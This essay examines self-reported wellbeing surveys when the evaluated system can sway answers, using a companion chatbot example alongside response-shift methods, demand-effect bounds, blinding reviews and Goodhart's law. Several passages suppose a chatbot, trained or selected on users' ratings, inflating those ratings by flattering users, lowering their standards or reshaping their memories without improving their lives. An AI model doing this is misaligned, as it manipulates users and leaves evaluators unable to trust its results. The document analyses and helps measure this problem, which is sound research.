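# Self-reported wellbeing as an outcome measure when the system being evaluated can influence respondents

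## What wellbeing surveys measure, and where a system can affect the answer

Self-reported wellbeing is a person's own answer to a question about how their life is going or how they feel. Governments, companies and researchers collect these answers to judge policies, products and treatments. If people rate their lives higher after a change, the change probably did them some good. That inference is usually reasonable, but it becomes doubtful when the thing being evaluated can also affect how people answer. Governments, chatbots and recommender systems (software that picks which posts or videos a person sees) can all do this, so ratings may rise even if people's lives stay the same.

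Wellbeing surveys are now routine. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines on them for national statistics offices and updated the guidelines in 2025. The opening chapter, *Measuring subjective well-being* (OECD, 2025), reports that by 2023 close to 90% of OECD members asked about life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys, and over half had included such measures in a national wellbeing initiative. Some countries use the results when preparing their budgets.

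### What the questions are

The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia, a sense that one is living well and that one's activities are worthwhile.

The main life evaluation question is about life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their life. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends the wording "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). It recommends this question for statistics offices that have room for only one. According to its notes for interviewers, the answer should reflect a considered judgement rather than the respondent's mood at that moment.

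Affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given time, as distinct from how they judge their life. Surveys usually measure it by having respondents rate from 0 to 10 how much of the previous day they felt happy, worried, calm or sad. These questions are in an optional OECD module, not in the OECD's short core set, where the only affect item is average pain over the past seven days. The OECD advises against using the module in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, since any one person's yesterday may have been unusual.

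For purpose, respondents rate from 0 to 10 how far they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile".

Researchers often prefer longer questionnaires because several questions on one topic average out some of the noise in each answer. Diener, Emmons, Larsen and Griffin published the standard questionnaire for life satisfaction, the *Satisfaction with Life Scale*, in 1985. Respondents rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals range from 5 to 35 (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health). In the University of Connecticut's copy of the scale (2024), a total of 20 is neutral and anything above 30 counts as extremely satisfied. The first statement is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal," so a respondent's score will change if either their life or their ideal changes.

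*The PERMA-Profiler* (Butler and Kern, 2016) measures a broader range of wellbeing. It is based on psychologist Martin Seligman's five elements of a flourishing life, which are positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Respondents answer 23 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Fifteen cover the five elements, with three questions each, and one of those on meaning is about leading "a purposeful and meaningful life". The other eight cover overall happiness, negative emotions, loneliness and physical health, and were included partly to discourage respondents from giving the same answer to every question. In early samples, scores on the whole instrument correlated at 0.79 with life satisfaction, so the two overlap heavily. Positive and negative emotion correlated at only −0.49, well short of the −1 expected if feeling good were simply the reverse of feeling bad, even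 allowing for noise in both measures.

Loneliness has its own survey, which is an obvious choice for research on companion chatbots. The psychologist Daniel Russell's *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) has 20 questions about how often a person feels disconnected from others. Respondents choose from four answers ranging from never to always, according to SPARQtools, a Stanford collection of questionnaires.

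These instruments are reliable by the usual tests. Russell found a coefficient alpha of 0.89 to 0.94 (alpha measures how closely answers to different items move together, with a maximum of 1), and people's scores a year apart correlated at 0.73. For the PERMA-Profiler as a whole, alpha was 0.94 across nearly 32,000 people. But these figures reflect random noise in the scores, so they are no evidence against an influence that shifts everyone's answers by the same amount. If a system raised every respondent's answer to every item by one point, the items would still move together exactly as before, so alpha would not change, and neither would the correlation between this year's scores and last year's.

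### Why ask people at all

People have access to their own lives that nobody else has. The OECD therefore does not allow one member of a household to answer wellbeing questions for another, though statisticians accept such proxy answers for facts like the number of rooms in a home.

No one can check a feeling directly, so people's access to their own feelings would not by itself make their survey answers very useful. The better argument is that the answers correlate with later events. The OECD has gathered evidence linking life satisfaction, positive affect and a sense of purpose to future physical and mental health, to how people do in education and at work, and to how they vote.

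Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, ran the most direct test of whether satisfaction ratings predict later events. They used surveys that have followed the same people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for decades. They compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the next. Across four kinds of event in three countries, a single satisfaction rating predicted better than a set of economic and social variables (income, employment, education, marital status, children and others) in nine of twelve comparisons.

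The margins were often slim. For moving house in Germany, the satisfaction number explained 0.091 of the variation and the economic variables explained 0.089. The economic variables predicted hospital stays better in two countries out of three. Kaiser and Oswald grant that nine out of twelve is not conclusive. Their second finding is more persuasive. When a person's satisfaction fell below their own average, they became more likely to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line. People who picked their numbers at random would not produce that pattern. How people put a consistent number on a feeling remains, in Kaiser and Oswald's words, "an unsolved puzzle".

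This is a decent case for self-report, but it rests on surveys by organisations that were not also running the respondents' homes, jobs or marriages. A low job rating predicted quitting because a bad job tends to cause both. If somebody talks an employee into a higher rating without changing the job, the employee may quit anyway, and the rating no longer predicts quitting. Or the employee may stay, in which case the rating predicts as well as ever but the job is still bad. We cannot tell from correlations in ordinary surveys which would happen, because those surveys contain few such cases.

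### From a life to a number

Suppose a developer runs a companion chatbot, which people talk to for company and emotional support. Once a week, the OECD's life satisfaction question appears in the chat window, and users reply with a number from 0 to 10. Over six months, the average rises from 6.2 to 6.6. The developer would like to say that the chatbot makes people's lives better.

Between a user's life and the number on the company's chart there are several steps:

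1. The user has certain circumstances: health, money, work, people they see.
2. The circumstances, along with much else, make the user feel better or worse.
3. When the question comes, the user judges their life against some standard, such as an ideal, their own past or the people around them.
4. The user turns that judgement into a number and gives it to someone, in some setting.

The average also depends on who answers and when.

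This is a simplification, because feelings also affect circumstances, and a person may judge their life without giving much thought to their feelings. The third step also matters more than it may seem to. Kaiser and Oswald note that some researchers think the numbers mostly reflect a frame of reference that people take from social comparison and past experience.

Even in ordinary surveys, the later steps cause problems. The OECD notes that people report higher wellbeing over the phone than face to face, and lower wellbeing on the web, although the web difference is sometimes too small to matter. Answers about yesterday vary with the season and the day of the week. Earlier questions can affect answers to later ones, so the OECD recommends putting the wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, after neutral items such as age and household size, and never straight after anything emotional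 or anything that hints at social rank. This advice assumes that the survey designer controls the setting and has no interest in the result.

A drug or a policy mostly acts on the first two steps. A painkiller changes how the patient feels, and a housing subsidy changes where the tenant lives. Some influence can still reach the later steps. Patients who know they got the real drug may give the hopeful answer they think the doctor wants (a demand effect), which is one reason trials use placebos, and a government can campaign on how well everyone is doing or pick a good month for the survey. But because a pill or a subsidy can't talk to respondents, an evaluator can usually have someone else ask the questions and hold the later steps fixed.

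The companion chatbot can affect every step in producing an answer. Its suggestions may lead a user to join a choir and make friends there, a change in circumstances that presumably everyone hopes for. Its messages may cheer the user up for the evening. They may also persuade the user that the life they had wanted was unrealistic, so that they now rate the same life a 7 (psychologists call such a change in standards or priorities a response shift). Or the user may have grown fond of the chatbot and type an 8 because a 5 feels unkind. Any mixture of these effects could explain the rise from 6.2 to 6.6. The next section discusses how to tell them apart.

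The average can also rise without any user's answer changing. Suppose 100 users answer in the first month, 20 with a 3 and 80 with a 7, for an average of 6.2. If half of the users who answered 3 then stop using the product and the other 90 users answer as before, the average rises to about 6.6. Timing can also raise the average if the question tends to appear at the end of a warm conversation rather than after the user has been away for three days.

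A system doesn't need to be especially capable to affect survey answers in these ways, though a more capable one can affect them more. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect people to use assistants as counsellors and companions, and to consult them when choosing life goals. They warn that fluent conversation and heavy personalisation, which make assistants useful, also leave people open to inappropriate influence. When someone who chose their life goals with an assistant's help rates the statement "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", the assistant can have influenced both their life and the ideal they compare it with.

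Recommender systems can affect the third step without any conversation, because they select the people users compare themselves with. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, quotes a 2017 review by Verduyn and colleagues, who concluded that passive use of social networks provokes social comparison and envy and so lowers wellbeing. If one selection of posts can lower people's view of their own lives this way, another can presumably raise it.

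Asking every week makes this problem worse. The OECD wrote its question for surveys that go out about once a year, or once a quarter at most. Few people change jobs, move house or recover from an illness in a typical week, so most of the weekly change in answers probably comes from the later steps. According to *Positive AI* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024), one of the main difficulties of designing AI for wellbeing is that wellbeing changes slowly while developers adjust their systems fast.

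### Metrics and targets

How much it matters that the system can influence these steps depends on what the company does with the number. A score is a metric when people use it to describe a system, and a target when they use it to train, select or reward the system. The companion chatbot's weekly average is a metric if the company only charts it in the annual report. It becomes a target if the company trains the chatbot to get higher ratings, tests two versions and releases the one whose users rate their lives higher, or ties a product manager's bonus to the average. The last two uses make it a target even though no algorithm receives the number.

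Large platforms have already turned survey answers into targets. Stray reconstructed two cases from public statements and interviews. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told his product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content, citing research on wellbeing. Thousands of users on a panel reported which content they found meaningful. Facebook's engineers built a model to predict meaningful interactions and used its predictions to rank posts. YouTube had for years pursued watch time on the theory that people who watch longer are happier. From 2015 it also asked users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, and used their answers to tune the recommender.

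Neither company asked people how their lives were going, so their surveys measured proxies for wellbeing at best. Both cases still show that survey answers can substantially influence a commercial system. Facebook estimated that its changes to video cut time on the site by about 5% in one quarter, or 50 million hours a day.

Stray broadly supports this direction and proposes that companies use established wellbeing measures both as goals for managers and as objectives for algorithms. Van der Maden and colleagues also want wellbeing to be the overall aim, which is more appealing than watch time. But when a wellbeing score becomes a target, the process of improving the system favours anything that raises the score, including influence on how people answer. That influence is a side effect, and may be small, when the score is used only as a metric. A companion chatbot trained on its weekly ratings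 would get the same reward for a message that led a user to join a choir as for one that made the user feel unkind about giving a 5, if both raised the rating equally.

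## Better lives, changed standards and changed answers

Suppose users of the companion chatbot rate their lives at 6.0 on average in January and at 7.0 in July. Their lives may have improved, their standards may have changed, or unhappy users may have stopped answering. Users may also be giving higher answers even though their lives and standards are the same, because they want to please someone or find a low number embarrassing (social desirability).

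Dropouts are the easiest of these explanations to handle. The evaluator compares January with July only for users who answered both times, and reports how many others left and how they had rated their lives. Suppose the same users answered in both months. The remaining explanations are harder to separate because each appears in the data as the same change from a 6 to a 7.

### How standards move

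Researchers who studied organisations ran into this problem early. Consultants tried to improve how a company worked and measured the result by questioning employees before and after. In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in such answers. Alpha change is movement along a fixed scale. In beta change, the intervals on the scale stretch or shrink, so an employee who rates trust in the team at 5 both times may mean different amounts of trust. In gamma change, the employee's concept of trust itself has changed.

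According to *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, a researcher should rule out gamma change and then beta change before calling a difference real. The order makes sense because there is little point in checking whether respondents' standards have shifted if the question now means something different to them. The paper also argues for looking at individuals, because earlier methods treated these changes as happening to a whole group. If half the chatbot's users raise their standards by a point and the other half lower theirs by a point, the average shift in standards is zero, even though nobody's January and July answers are comparable.

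Seriously ill patients often rate their quality of life higher than their medical condition would suggest. In *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) attributed this to response shift, which they saw as part of how patients adapt to illness. Response shift takes three forms.

Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standards. For example, a user who once compared herself with a successful sister starts comparing herself with people who are struggling, and she rates the same life a 7 instead of a 6.

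Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of life counts. Suppose a user rates his work at 4 and his friendships at 8. If both count equally, his overall rating is 6. If friendships come to count three times as much as work, it rises to 7 (a quarter of 4 plus three quarters of 8), even though his work and friendships haven't changed.

Reconceptualisation is a change in what the question means to the person answering it. Someone who took "life as a whole" to mean career and family may later take it to mean inner calm.

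Recalibration corresponds roughly to beta change and reconceptualisation to gamma change. Sprangers and Schwartz added reprioritisation.

*Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* describes a later dispute over whether these are types of response shift or ways it comes about. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* favours the second view, and its revised model ties response shift to the part of an observed change that can't be explained by change in the thing being measured. This is tidier, but it seems to make an evaluator's job harder, because working out how much of a rise is response shift would require already knowing how much the respondent's life had improved.

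There is fairly good evidence that patients change the standards and priorities by which they judge their wellbeing, which is known as response shift. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of fourteen qualitative studies, found that researchers in all fourteen inferred response shift from what patients told them. Patients recalibrated by comparing themselves with their own earlier health or with people in poorer health, and changed their priorities to compensate for what they had lost through illness. These studies set out to examine response shift, so they can't show how common it is. But people discuss such comparisons and changes of priority with confidants, and a companion chatbot could encourage any of them.

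Standards can also rise. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* quotes patients who were surprised by how well they felt, including one who said "I never knew that I could feel like this". A person who discovers that life can be better than they had thought may answer 7 both before and after their life improves, so the survey will miss the improvement. A person who lowers their standards may have sensibly accepted their life as it is, or somebody may have talked them out of wanting more. Whether that discredits their answer is discussed later, in connection with manipulation.

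A randomised control group does not solve the problem. It shows how ratings would have changed without the chatbot, which accounts for influences such as summer weather or a better job market. But if the chatbot changes its users' standards, the control group keeps its old ones, and the two groups answer July's question on different scales. *Invalidity of True Experiments* makes this argument about a class of biases that affect everybody at the start and that the treatment then reduces. One of its examples is people who exaggerate their troubles to get into a programme. Once admitted, they no longer have a reason to exaggerate, so their scores can improve even if the programme does nothing for them.

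### Re-rating the past

The usual way to detect recalibration is the then-test, also called the retrospective pretest. In the chatbot example it works as follows:

1. In January, users rate their lives. The average is 6.0.
2. In July, they rate their lives again. The average is 7.0.
3. Shortly after the July question, they rate their January lives a second time, judging as they would judge today. The average is 6.4.

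Both ratings describe life in January, so if users remember it accurately, the difference of 0.4 must come from a change in their standards. The other 0.6, from 6.4 to 7.0, is the change from January to July on the scale users applied in July.

Howard, Ralph, Gulanick, Maxwell and Gerber recommended this method in 1979 for evaluating training. *Retrospective Pretest* explains that people starting a course often don't know enough to judge how little they know. After the course, they rate their earlier selves lower than they did at the start, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison understates what they learned. The chatbot's users instead re-rate their earlier lives higher, so the ordinary comparison overstates their gain.

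Some evidence from training suggests that the then-test gives better answers. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* compared both methods with an objective measure of change and found that the then-test agreed with it more closely. It also found a smaller shift when the points on the scale had explicit descriptions, which are an easy improvement to any survey. The support for the then-test may not carry over to life satisfaction because, unlike learning, life satisfaction has no objective measure to check the answers against.

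The method also depends on two assumptions. One is that people answer both July questions in the same frame of mind, which is why researchers ask them close together. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, a study of how people arrive at their then-test answers, states this assumption and argues, as its title indicates, that the method replaces some biases with others.

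The other assumption is that people remember their earlier state accurately. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, concluded that faulty recall probably affects their retrospective ratings and that evaluators should adjust for it. People may also adjust their ratings of the past to fit how much they think they should have changed. *Assessment of two different types of bias affecting the results* looked for this by letting some medical students see their current and retrospective ratings side by side. The measured gain grew by only 1.4 percentage points. The shift between the original and retrospective ratings was also small, with an effect size below 0.2.

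Medical students rating their own skills have less reason to flatter anyone than people who have grown fond of a programme. *The Retrospective Pretest: An Imperfect but Useful Tool* warns that workshop participants may report learning that never happened to make the people running the workshop look good. They can do this as easily by underrating their past abilities as by overrating their present ones. Asking about past and present in separate surveys seems to help a little. *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data* (Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen, 2011) compared four designs and found that separate surveys gave the most comparable levels of validity for the retrospective ratings.

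Some evaluations have no original rating. *Flourishing during stages of substance use recovery among members of The Phoenix* asked members of a sober community in the United States to recall how they felt when they joined and to report how they felt now. This may be the only practical way to study people who joined years ago. But a recovery community gives its members a story about how bad things were before, and without a rating from the time, researchers cannot tell whether that story has affected their memories.

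### Rating somebody else's life

Anchoring vignettes can show whether respondents have changed how they use a scale, without relying on their memory. The survey describes an invented person in a few sentences. For example, Maria has a steady job that bores her, sees friends about once a month and sleeps badly. Respondents rate Maria's life on the same scale as their own, in January and again in July. The description is the same both times, so if her average rating rises from 5.0 to 5.4, respondents have changed how they use the numbers.

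With several vignettes, the evaluator can also use the order of the ratings instead of the numbers. Suppose a user rates herself between Maria and a better-off character called Tom in January, and above Tom in July. That is better evidence of improvement than a rise in her own rating from 6 to 7. If her rating is higher in July but still falls between theirs, because she also rates Maria and Tom higher, she has probably changed how she uses the scale.

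This works only if respondents judge the characters by the standards they use for themselves, and if they picture the same life each time they read the description. Either condition can fail, and a chatbot could be the cause. If it persuades a user that she never needed a promotion to be happy, she may lower her standard for her own life but not for Maria's. Her own rating would then rise because her standard had changed, but her vignette ratings would not reveal the change. The chatbot may instead make her more charitable about other people's lives. She would then rate Maria's life higher, and the evaluator would correct her own rating for a change in standards that never affected it. Short descriptions also leave out details, which a cheerful reader may fill in more generously than a gloomy one.

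Vignettes are not much use for detecting demand effects, since a user who inflates her own rating to please the chatbot has no obvious reason to inflate her rating of Maria. This is a weakness if vignettes are the only check, but a small advantage if the evaluator measures demand separately, because the two measurements are less likely to count the same thing twice.

### Measuring the wish to please

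An evaluator can't see how much of an answer comes from the wish to please. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, address this by deliberately adding pressure to please. They tell some participants that the researchers expect people to do more of something than they normally would, and tell others that the researchers expect less. What people would do with nobody to please should lie between what the two groups do.

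Suppose researchers apply this method to the chatbot's users in July. Users who read nothing about the researchers' expectations give an average rating of 7.0. Those who read that the researchers expect lower ratings than normal average 6.8, and those who read that they expect higher ratings average 7.1. The honest average should then be between 6.8 and 7.1, so the wish to please can have added at most 0.2 to the 7.0.

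The evaluator needs to do the same with the control group, because a comparison between groups contains two demand effects:

*observed difference = true difference + demand among users − demand among controls*

Demand effects cancel out if they are equal in both groups. But de Quidt and colleagues point out that randomisation doesn't make them equal, because the treatment may change what people think the researchers want. That seems likely with a companion chatbot, since people in the control group have no chatbot to favour in their answers. Suppose the controls average 6.1 in July whichever message they read. The data are then consistent with a difference between the groups of 0.7 (6.8 minus 6.1) to 1.0 (7.1 minus 6.1).

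De Quidt and colleagues tried the method on about 19,000 people in seven online experiments, using eleven standard economics tasks such as dividing money with a stranger, making a risky investment or working for pay. Mild messages about what the researchers expected produced an average gap of 0.13 standard deviations between the high and low groups, and in most tasks the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A stronger message, beginning "You will do us a favor if", produced an average gap of 0.6 standard deviations, and as much as 1.06 in one task. If life satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.13 standard deviations is about a quarter of a point and 0.6 is 1.2 points, which is more than the whole rise in the chatbot example.

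They conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest. That seems right for an anonymous online study, but it may not hold for a companion chatbot. None of the tasks was a question about wellbeing. With the mild messages, the largest gap (0.29) came from the game in which players decide how much to give back to a partner who has trusted them with money. A user who feels the chatbot has been good to her is in a somewhat similar position.

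The method also depends on people following the messages. Most did, at least in the games where de Quidt and colleagues could check individuals. According to their *Online Appendix*, when they asked people to give more in the money-dividing game, 180 of 266 did and 7 gave less. In the investment game, 16 of 247 changed their choice in the opposite direction from the one requested.

A more serious difficulty is that, in the mathematical model behind the method, the limits hold only if participants find the added message at least as informative about the researchers' wishes as everything else in the study. A single sentence easily meets this condition in a ten-minute experiment with strangers, but it may not after six months of affectionate conversation with a chatbot. The sentence is also about what the researchers want, when the user may be thinking of the chatbot's feelings. If the condition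 fails, the true average can be below 6.8 without the evaluator knowing.

Social desirability is a separate problem, as de Quidt and colleagues note, because people may give the answer that seems respectable regardless of what they think the researcher wants. A user who has absorbed the idea that grateful people are happy might answer 7 no matter who asks. Messages about the researchers' expectations would not necessarily reveal this, and they would not reveal the effect of timing if the July question happened to follow pleasant conversations and the January one did not. Asking at random times, away from the app, would be a check on timing effects.

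### Dividing up a one-point rise

With these measurements, the evaluator can try to account for the rise from 6.0 to 7.0.

| Part of the rise | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | January as re-rated in July (6.4) minus January as rated at the time (6.0) | 0.4 |
| Demand | July rating (7.0) minus July rating when users read that researchers expect low answers (6.8) | 0.2 |
| Change without the chatbot | Rise in the control group, from 6.0 to 6.1 | 0.1 |
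| Remainder | 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 | 0.3 |

This leaves about a third of the original rise that could be real improvement. That estimate is a much better basis for a decision than the raw score, but 0.3 is less precise than it looks because the demand figure is a maximum. The demand test gives a range of 0.7 to 1.0, and subtracting 0.4 for recalibration leaves 0.3 to 0.6.

The subtraction also requires the parts to be separate, but they may overlap. A user who wants to make the chatbot look good might lower her rating of January when she re-rates it, which would add a demand effect to the then-test. The control group's 0.1 may include some shift in standards. The 0.4 may include changed priorities as well as recalibration, because people looking back may judge January by their current priorities. The 0.3 still includes any bias the tests did not detect, such as bias from social desirability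 or a well-timed question.

This kind of uncertainty is normal, and larger samples and better questions can reduce some of it. The problem is worse if the system can influence the measurements used for the correction. The then-test is easy to influence because it relies on respondents' memory of how they were doing earlier.

Suppose the chatbot often tells users how far they have come since a difficult winter. This encouragement need not be designed to affect a survey, but it may lead users to remember January as worse than it was. If they now re-rate January at 6.0 instead of 6.4, the calculated recalibration falls to zero and the remainder rises from 0.3 to 0.7. If they re-rate it at 5.6, the calculated recalibration is −0.4 and the remainder is 1.1, which is more than the entire rise the evaluator set out to explain. In both cases, users' lives in July are no better than in the first version,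 and their July ratings are no higher.

The error can also go the other way. A chatbot that helps people see the good in their past might lead them to re-rate January at 6.8. The remainder would then be −0.1, and the evaluator would conclude that the chatbot had done slightly more harm than good, even if it had improved their lives.

A control group can't separate changed memories from changed standards, because the chatbot has influenced neither in that group. It would help to compare what users remember about January with what they recorded at the time, such as how often they saw friends or how well they slept. But someone can remember the facts correctly and still come to feel differently about them. Vignettes are a more independent check. If the rating of Maria's vignette has gone up by 0.4 but the then-test shows no recalibration, the evaluator has reason to suspect that users' memories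 have changed.

### How large the effect is in medicine

Medicine has the most evidence on how much people's answers depend on knowing which treatment they received, because many trials hide the treatment from patients, which is called blinding. If knowing makes people report better results, trials without blinding should find larger effects. Two large reviews by overlapping groups of researchers tested this and reached very different results.

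Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, looked for trials that randomly assigned patients to a blinded comparison or an otherwise identical unblinded one. Such trials are rare, and they found twelve, with 3,869 patients. Ten were acupuncture trials with three groups, which received real acupuncture, sham acupuncture presented as another real treatment, or no treatment. Comparing real with sham acupuncture gives a blinded estimate of the effect, and comparing real acupuncture with no treatment gives an unblinded one.

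Patient-reported effects were on average 0.56 standard deviations larger without blinding (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.71), and the difference ranged from 0.12 to 1.06 across individual trials. A treatment with a true effect of 0.5, conventionally considered moderate, would therefore appear more than twice as effective as it was.

A demand effect is only part of the 0.56. According to Hróbjartsson and colleagues, the figure is mainly a mixture of patients reporting what they think others expect, the placebo effect, and differences in who drops out and who gets extra treatment. All of these are errors in a test of whether needles work, but the placebo effect is partly a benefit when the outcome is wellbeing, because a patient whose pain eases after a sham treatment really does feel better. In one of the trials, observers who did not know which treatment patients had received also timed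 how quickly people with arthritic knees could get up and walk. Blinding patients made almost no difference to these times (0.02, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.22). The unblinded patients apparently moved no better, but this result doesn't show whether they were in less pain.

Some patients in the trials also dropped out for reasons connected with the treatment. In the longer trials, an average of 7% of patients dropped out of the untreated groups, who knew they were getting nothing, compared with 4% of those receiving a sham treatment they believed was real.

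In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues compared blinded with unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of several trials on one question), covering 1,153 trials in total. For outcomes reported by patients, they had 18 meta-analyses with 132 trials. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.91, where 1 means no difference and anything lower means that unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.61 to 1.34, so the data are compatible with considerable exaggeration, with none, or with the reverse. When they left out trials whose blinding was unclear, the estimate rose to 1.10.

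Multiplying the logarithm of an odds ratio by about 0.55 converts it roughly into standard deviations, which makes the two results easier to compare. MetaBLIND's estimate becomes an exaggeration of 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from an exaggeration of 0.27 to an understatement of 0.16. This interval is too wide to show that blinding is unimportant. But even an exaggeration of 0.27 is well below the other result of 0.56, so imprecision alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

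Part of the explanation may be that MetaBLIND compares different trials, which can differ in much besides blinding, including their patients. *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel*, on hormone therapy in Estonia, suggests that blind and non-blind trials can end up with different participants even when they recruit from the same population. Moustgaard and colleagues think such differences would usually make blinding look more important than it is, though they can't rule out the opposite. They were surprised by their result and still recommend blinding wherever feasible.

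The treatments also differed, and this seems to matter more for chatbots. Of MetaBLIND's 18 meta-analyses with patient-reported outcomes, 12 were about drugs and only one was about a psychological, behavioural or educational treatment. Only two measured quality of life. The trials in the 2014 review were nearly all of acupuncture, where patients repeatedly spend time with a practitioner who knows what they are getting and may well believe in it. In the two trials that didn't involve acupuncture, which tested a herbal cold remedy and "distant healing" for chronic fatigue, the exaggeration was 0.17, which is within MetaBLIND's range, and could have been zero. The exaggeration was 0.62 in trials with more than two sessions and 0.34 in those with one or two.

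These comparisons cover twelve trials, and the acupuncture trials also had a different design from the other two, so they can't establish that personal contact is the cause. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, describe earlier findings as inconsistent. In dentistry, *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* found a difference of 0.19 between trials that blinded both patients and assessors and trials that did not, which falls between the two reviews' estimates. Knowing about a treatment probably changes answers most when the treatment involves repeated contact with someone who seems to care about the outcome. A companion chatbot is closer to acupuncture than to a pill in this way, and its users can't be kept from knowing that they have talked to it. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points,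 the acupuncture-heavy estimate comes to about 1.1 points on the life satisfaction scale and MetaBLIND's to about 0.1, so this effect could explain almost all of a one-point rise among chatbot users or very little of it.

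## What happens when a wellbeing score becomes a target

In the examples so far, the companion chatbot influenced survey answers by accident, and an evaluator tried to subtract the influence afterwards. Suppose instead that the developer builds a hundred versions of the chatbot and releases the one whose users rate their lives highest. Even if ratings reflected users' wellbeing fairly well before this selection, the chosen version's ratings probably overstate it, because a version can also score higher by leading users to rate the same life more generously.

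Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen: the measure and the goal may be only loosely correlated, the correlation may fail at extreme values, raising the measure may do nothing for the goal, or somebody may exploit the measure for their own ends.

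### When governments pursue happiness

The economist Bruno Frey has pressed this objection against national happiness indexes, which average citizens' ratings of their own lives. He made the case first with Alois Stutzer and later with Jana Gallus, at a time when Britain, France, Germany and China were announcing that they would pursue happiness, as Bhutan had long done. Frey and Stutzer (2010), in *Happiness and Public Choice*, argued that using such an index politically would distort it. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, set out the argument in more detail:

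1. While nothing depends on the answers, people answer truthfully, and accidents such as the weather cancel out in the average.
2. Once the government makes the index its main goal, an answer becomes a way to reward or punish the government. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government has a reason to understate her happiness, and a right-wing voter has a reason to overstate his.
3. Misreporting costs respondents nothing, because nobody can observe how happy they really are.
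4. The government wants the index to rise, since voters know little about the state of the country at first hand and rely on published figures.
5. The government can raise the index without making anyone happier. It can work on the public mood through the media, reorder the questions, leave out prisoners, chase up missing answers only in prosperous areas, discard very low answers as insincere or switch to a more flattering measure.
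6. Therefore the index stops being informative, and it may rise while people become less happy.

The claim that governments would manipulate a happiness index is mostly prediction. None of the three works describes a government that has done so, and the actual cases of manipulation that Frey and his co-authors cite all concern other statistics. Greece and Italy used accounting tricks to meet the deficit limit for joining the European Monetary Union, and governments have left the long-term unemployed out of unemployment figures. Frey's *Happiness and Public Policies* (2012) adds that Argentina reported inflation of 9.7% when the real rate was about 24%. There is evidence that a happiness index could be manipulated too, since asking about politics first can lower the happiness people report.

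The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring. Outsiders could check Argentina's inflation figure because anyone can collect prices, but they can't observe happiness in the same way. Their own surveys would probably still expose a government that deleted or invented answers.

The claim about strategic answers seems weaker. One answer among thousands has almost no effect on a national average, so the incentive to misreport is tiny. Frey argues that a tiny incentive is enough because respondents lose nothing by lying, but he assumes that most people feel no moral discomfort about it and offers no evidence. The effect on the average may also be small, because exaggerations in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Suppose 45% of respondents support the government and add half a point to their answers, while 35% oppose it and subtract half a point. The index is then 0.05 too high. If the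 percentages are reversed, it is 0.05 too low. The index would still partly measure the government's popularity.

If happiness were an official target, comparisons between groups would become even less reliable. Frey and Stutzer cite a study of ten European countries in which a ten-point rise in unemployment cut the share of left-wing people reporting high life satisfaction by 13.4 percentage points, against 5.6 points for right-wing people. They take this to show that the two groups differ in how much they care about unemployment. With a target in place, nobody could tell whether such a difference was real or came from strategic answering.

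Frey accepts that free media, academics and an independent statistics office can restrain a democratic government, though he doubts that the office would stay independent for long. His main remedy is to have many competing indexes, some based on objective data, because a government would struggle to manipulate them all. This should work against tampering with the figures, but it does less about influence on respondents, since the same people answer every survey. Frey and Stutzer imagine a government that lowers people's material aspirations so that they appreciate later gains more. Every happiness index might then rise even though people answered truthfully and nobody altered the figures.

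### What a single question leaves out

A wellbeing target can also go wrong when the government means well and everybody answers honestly. Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and Kimball argue that a life satisfaction answer may give some parts of a person's wellbeing less weight than the person does. If a government with a limited budget targets that answer, it will spend on whatever raises the answer most and neglect the rest. They cut this argument from a published paper, but it appears in a blog post, *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*.

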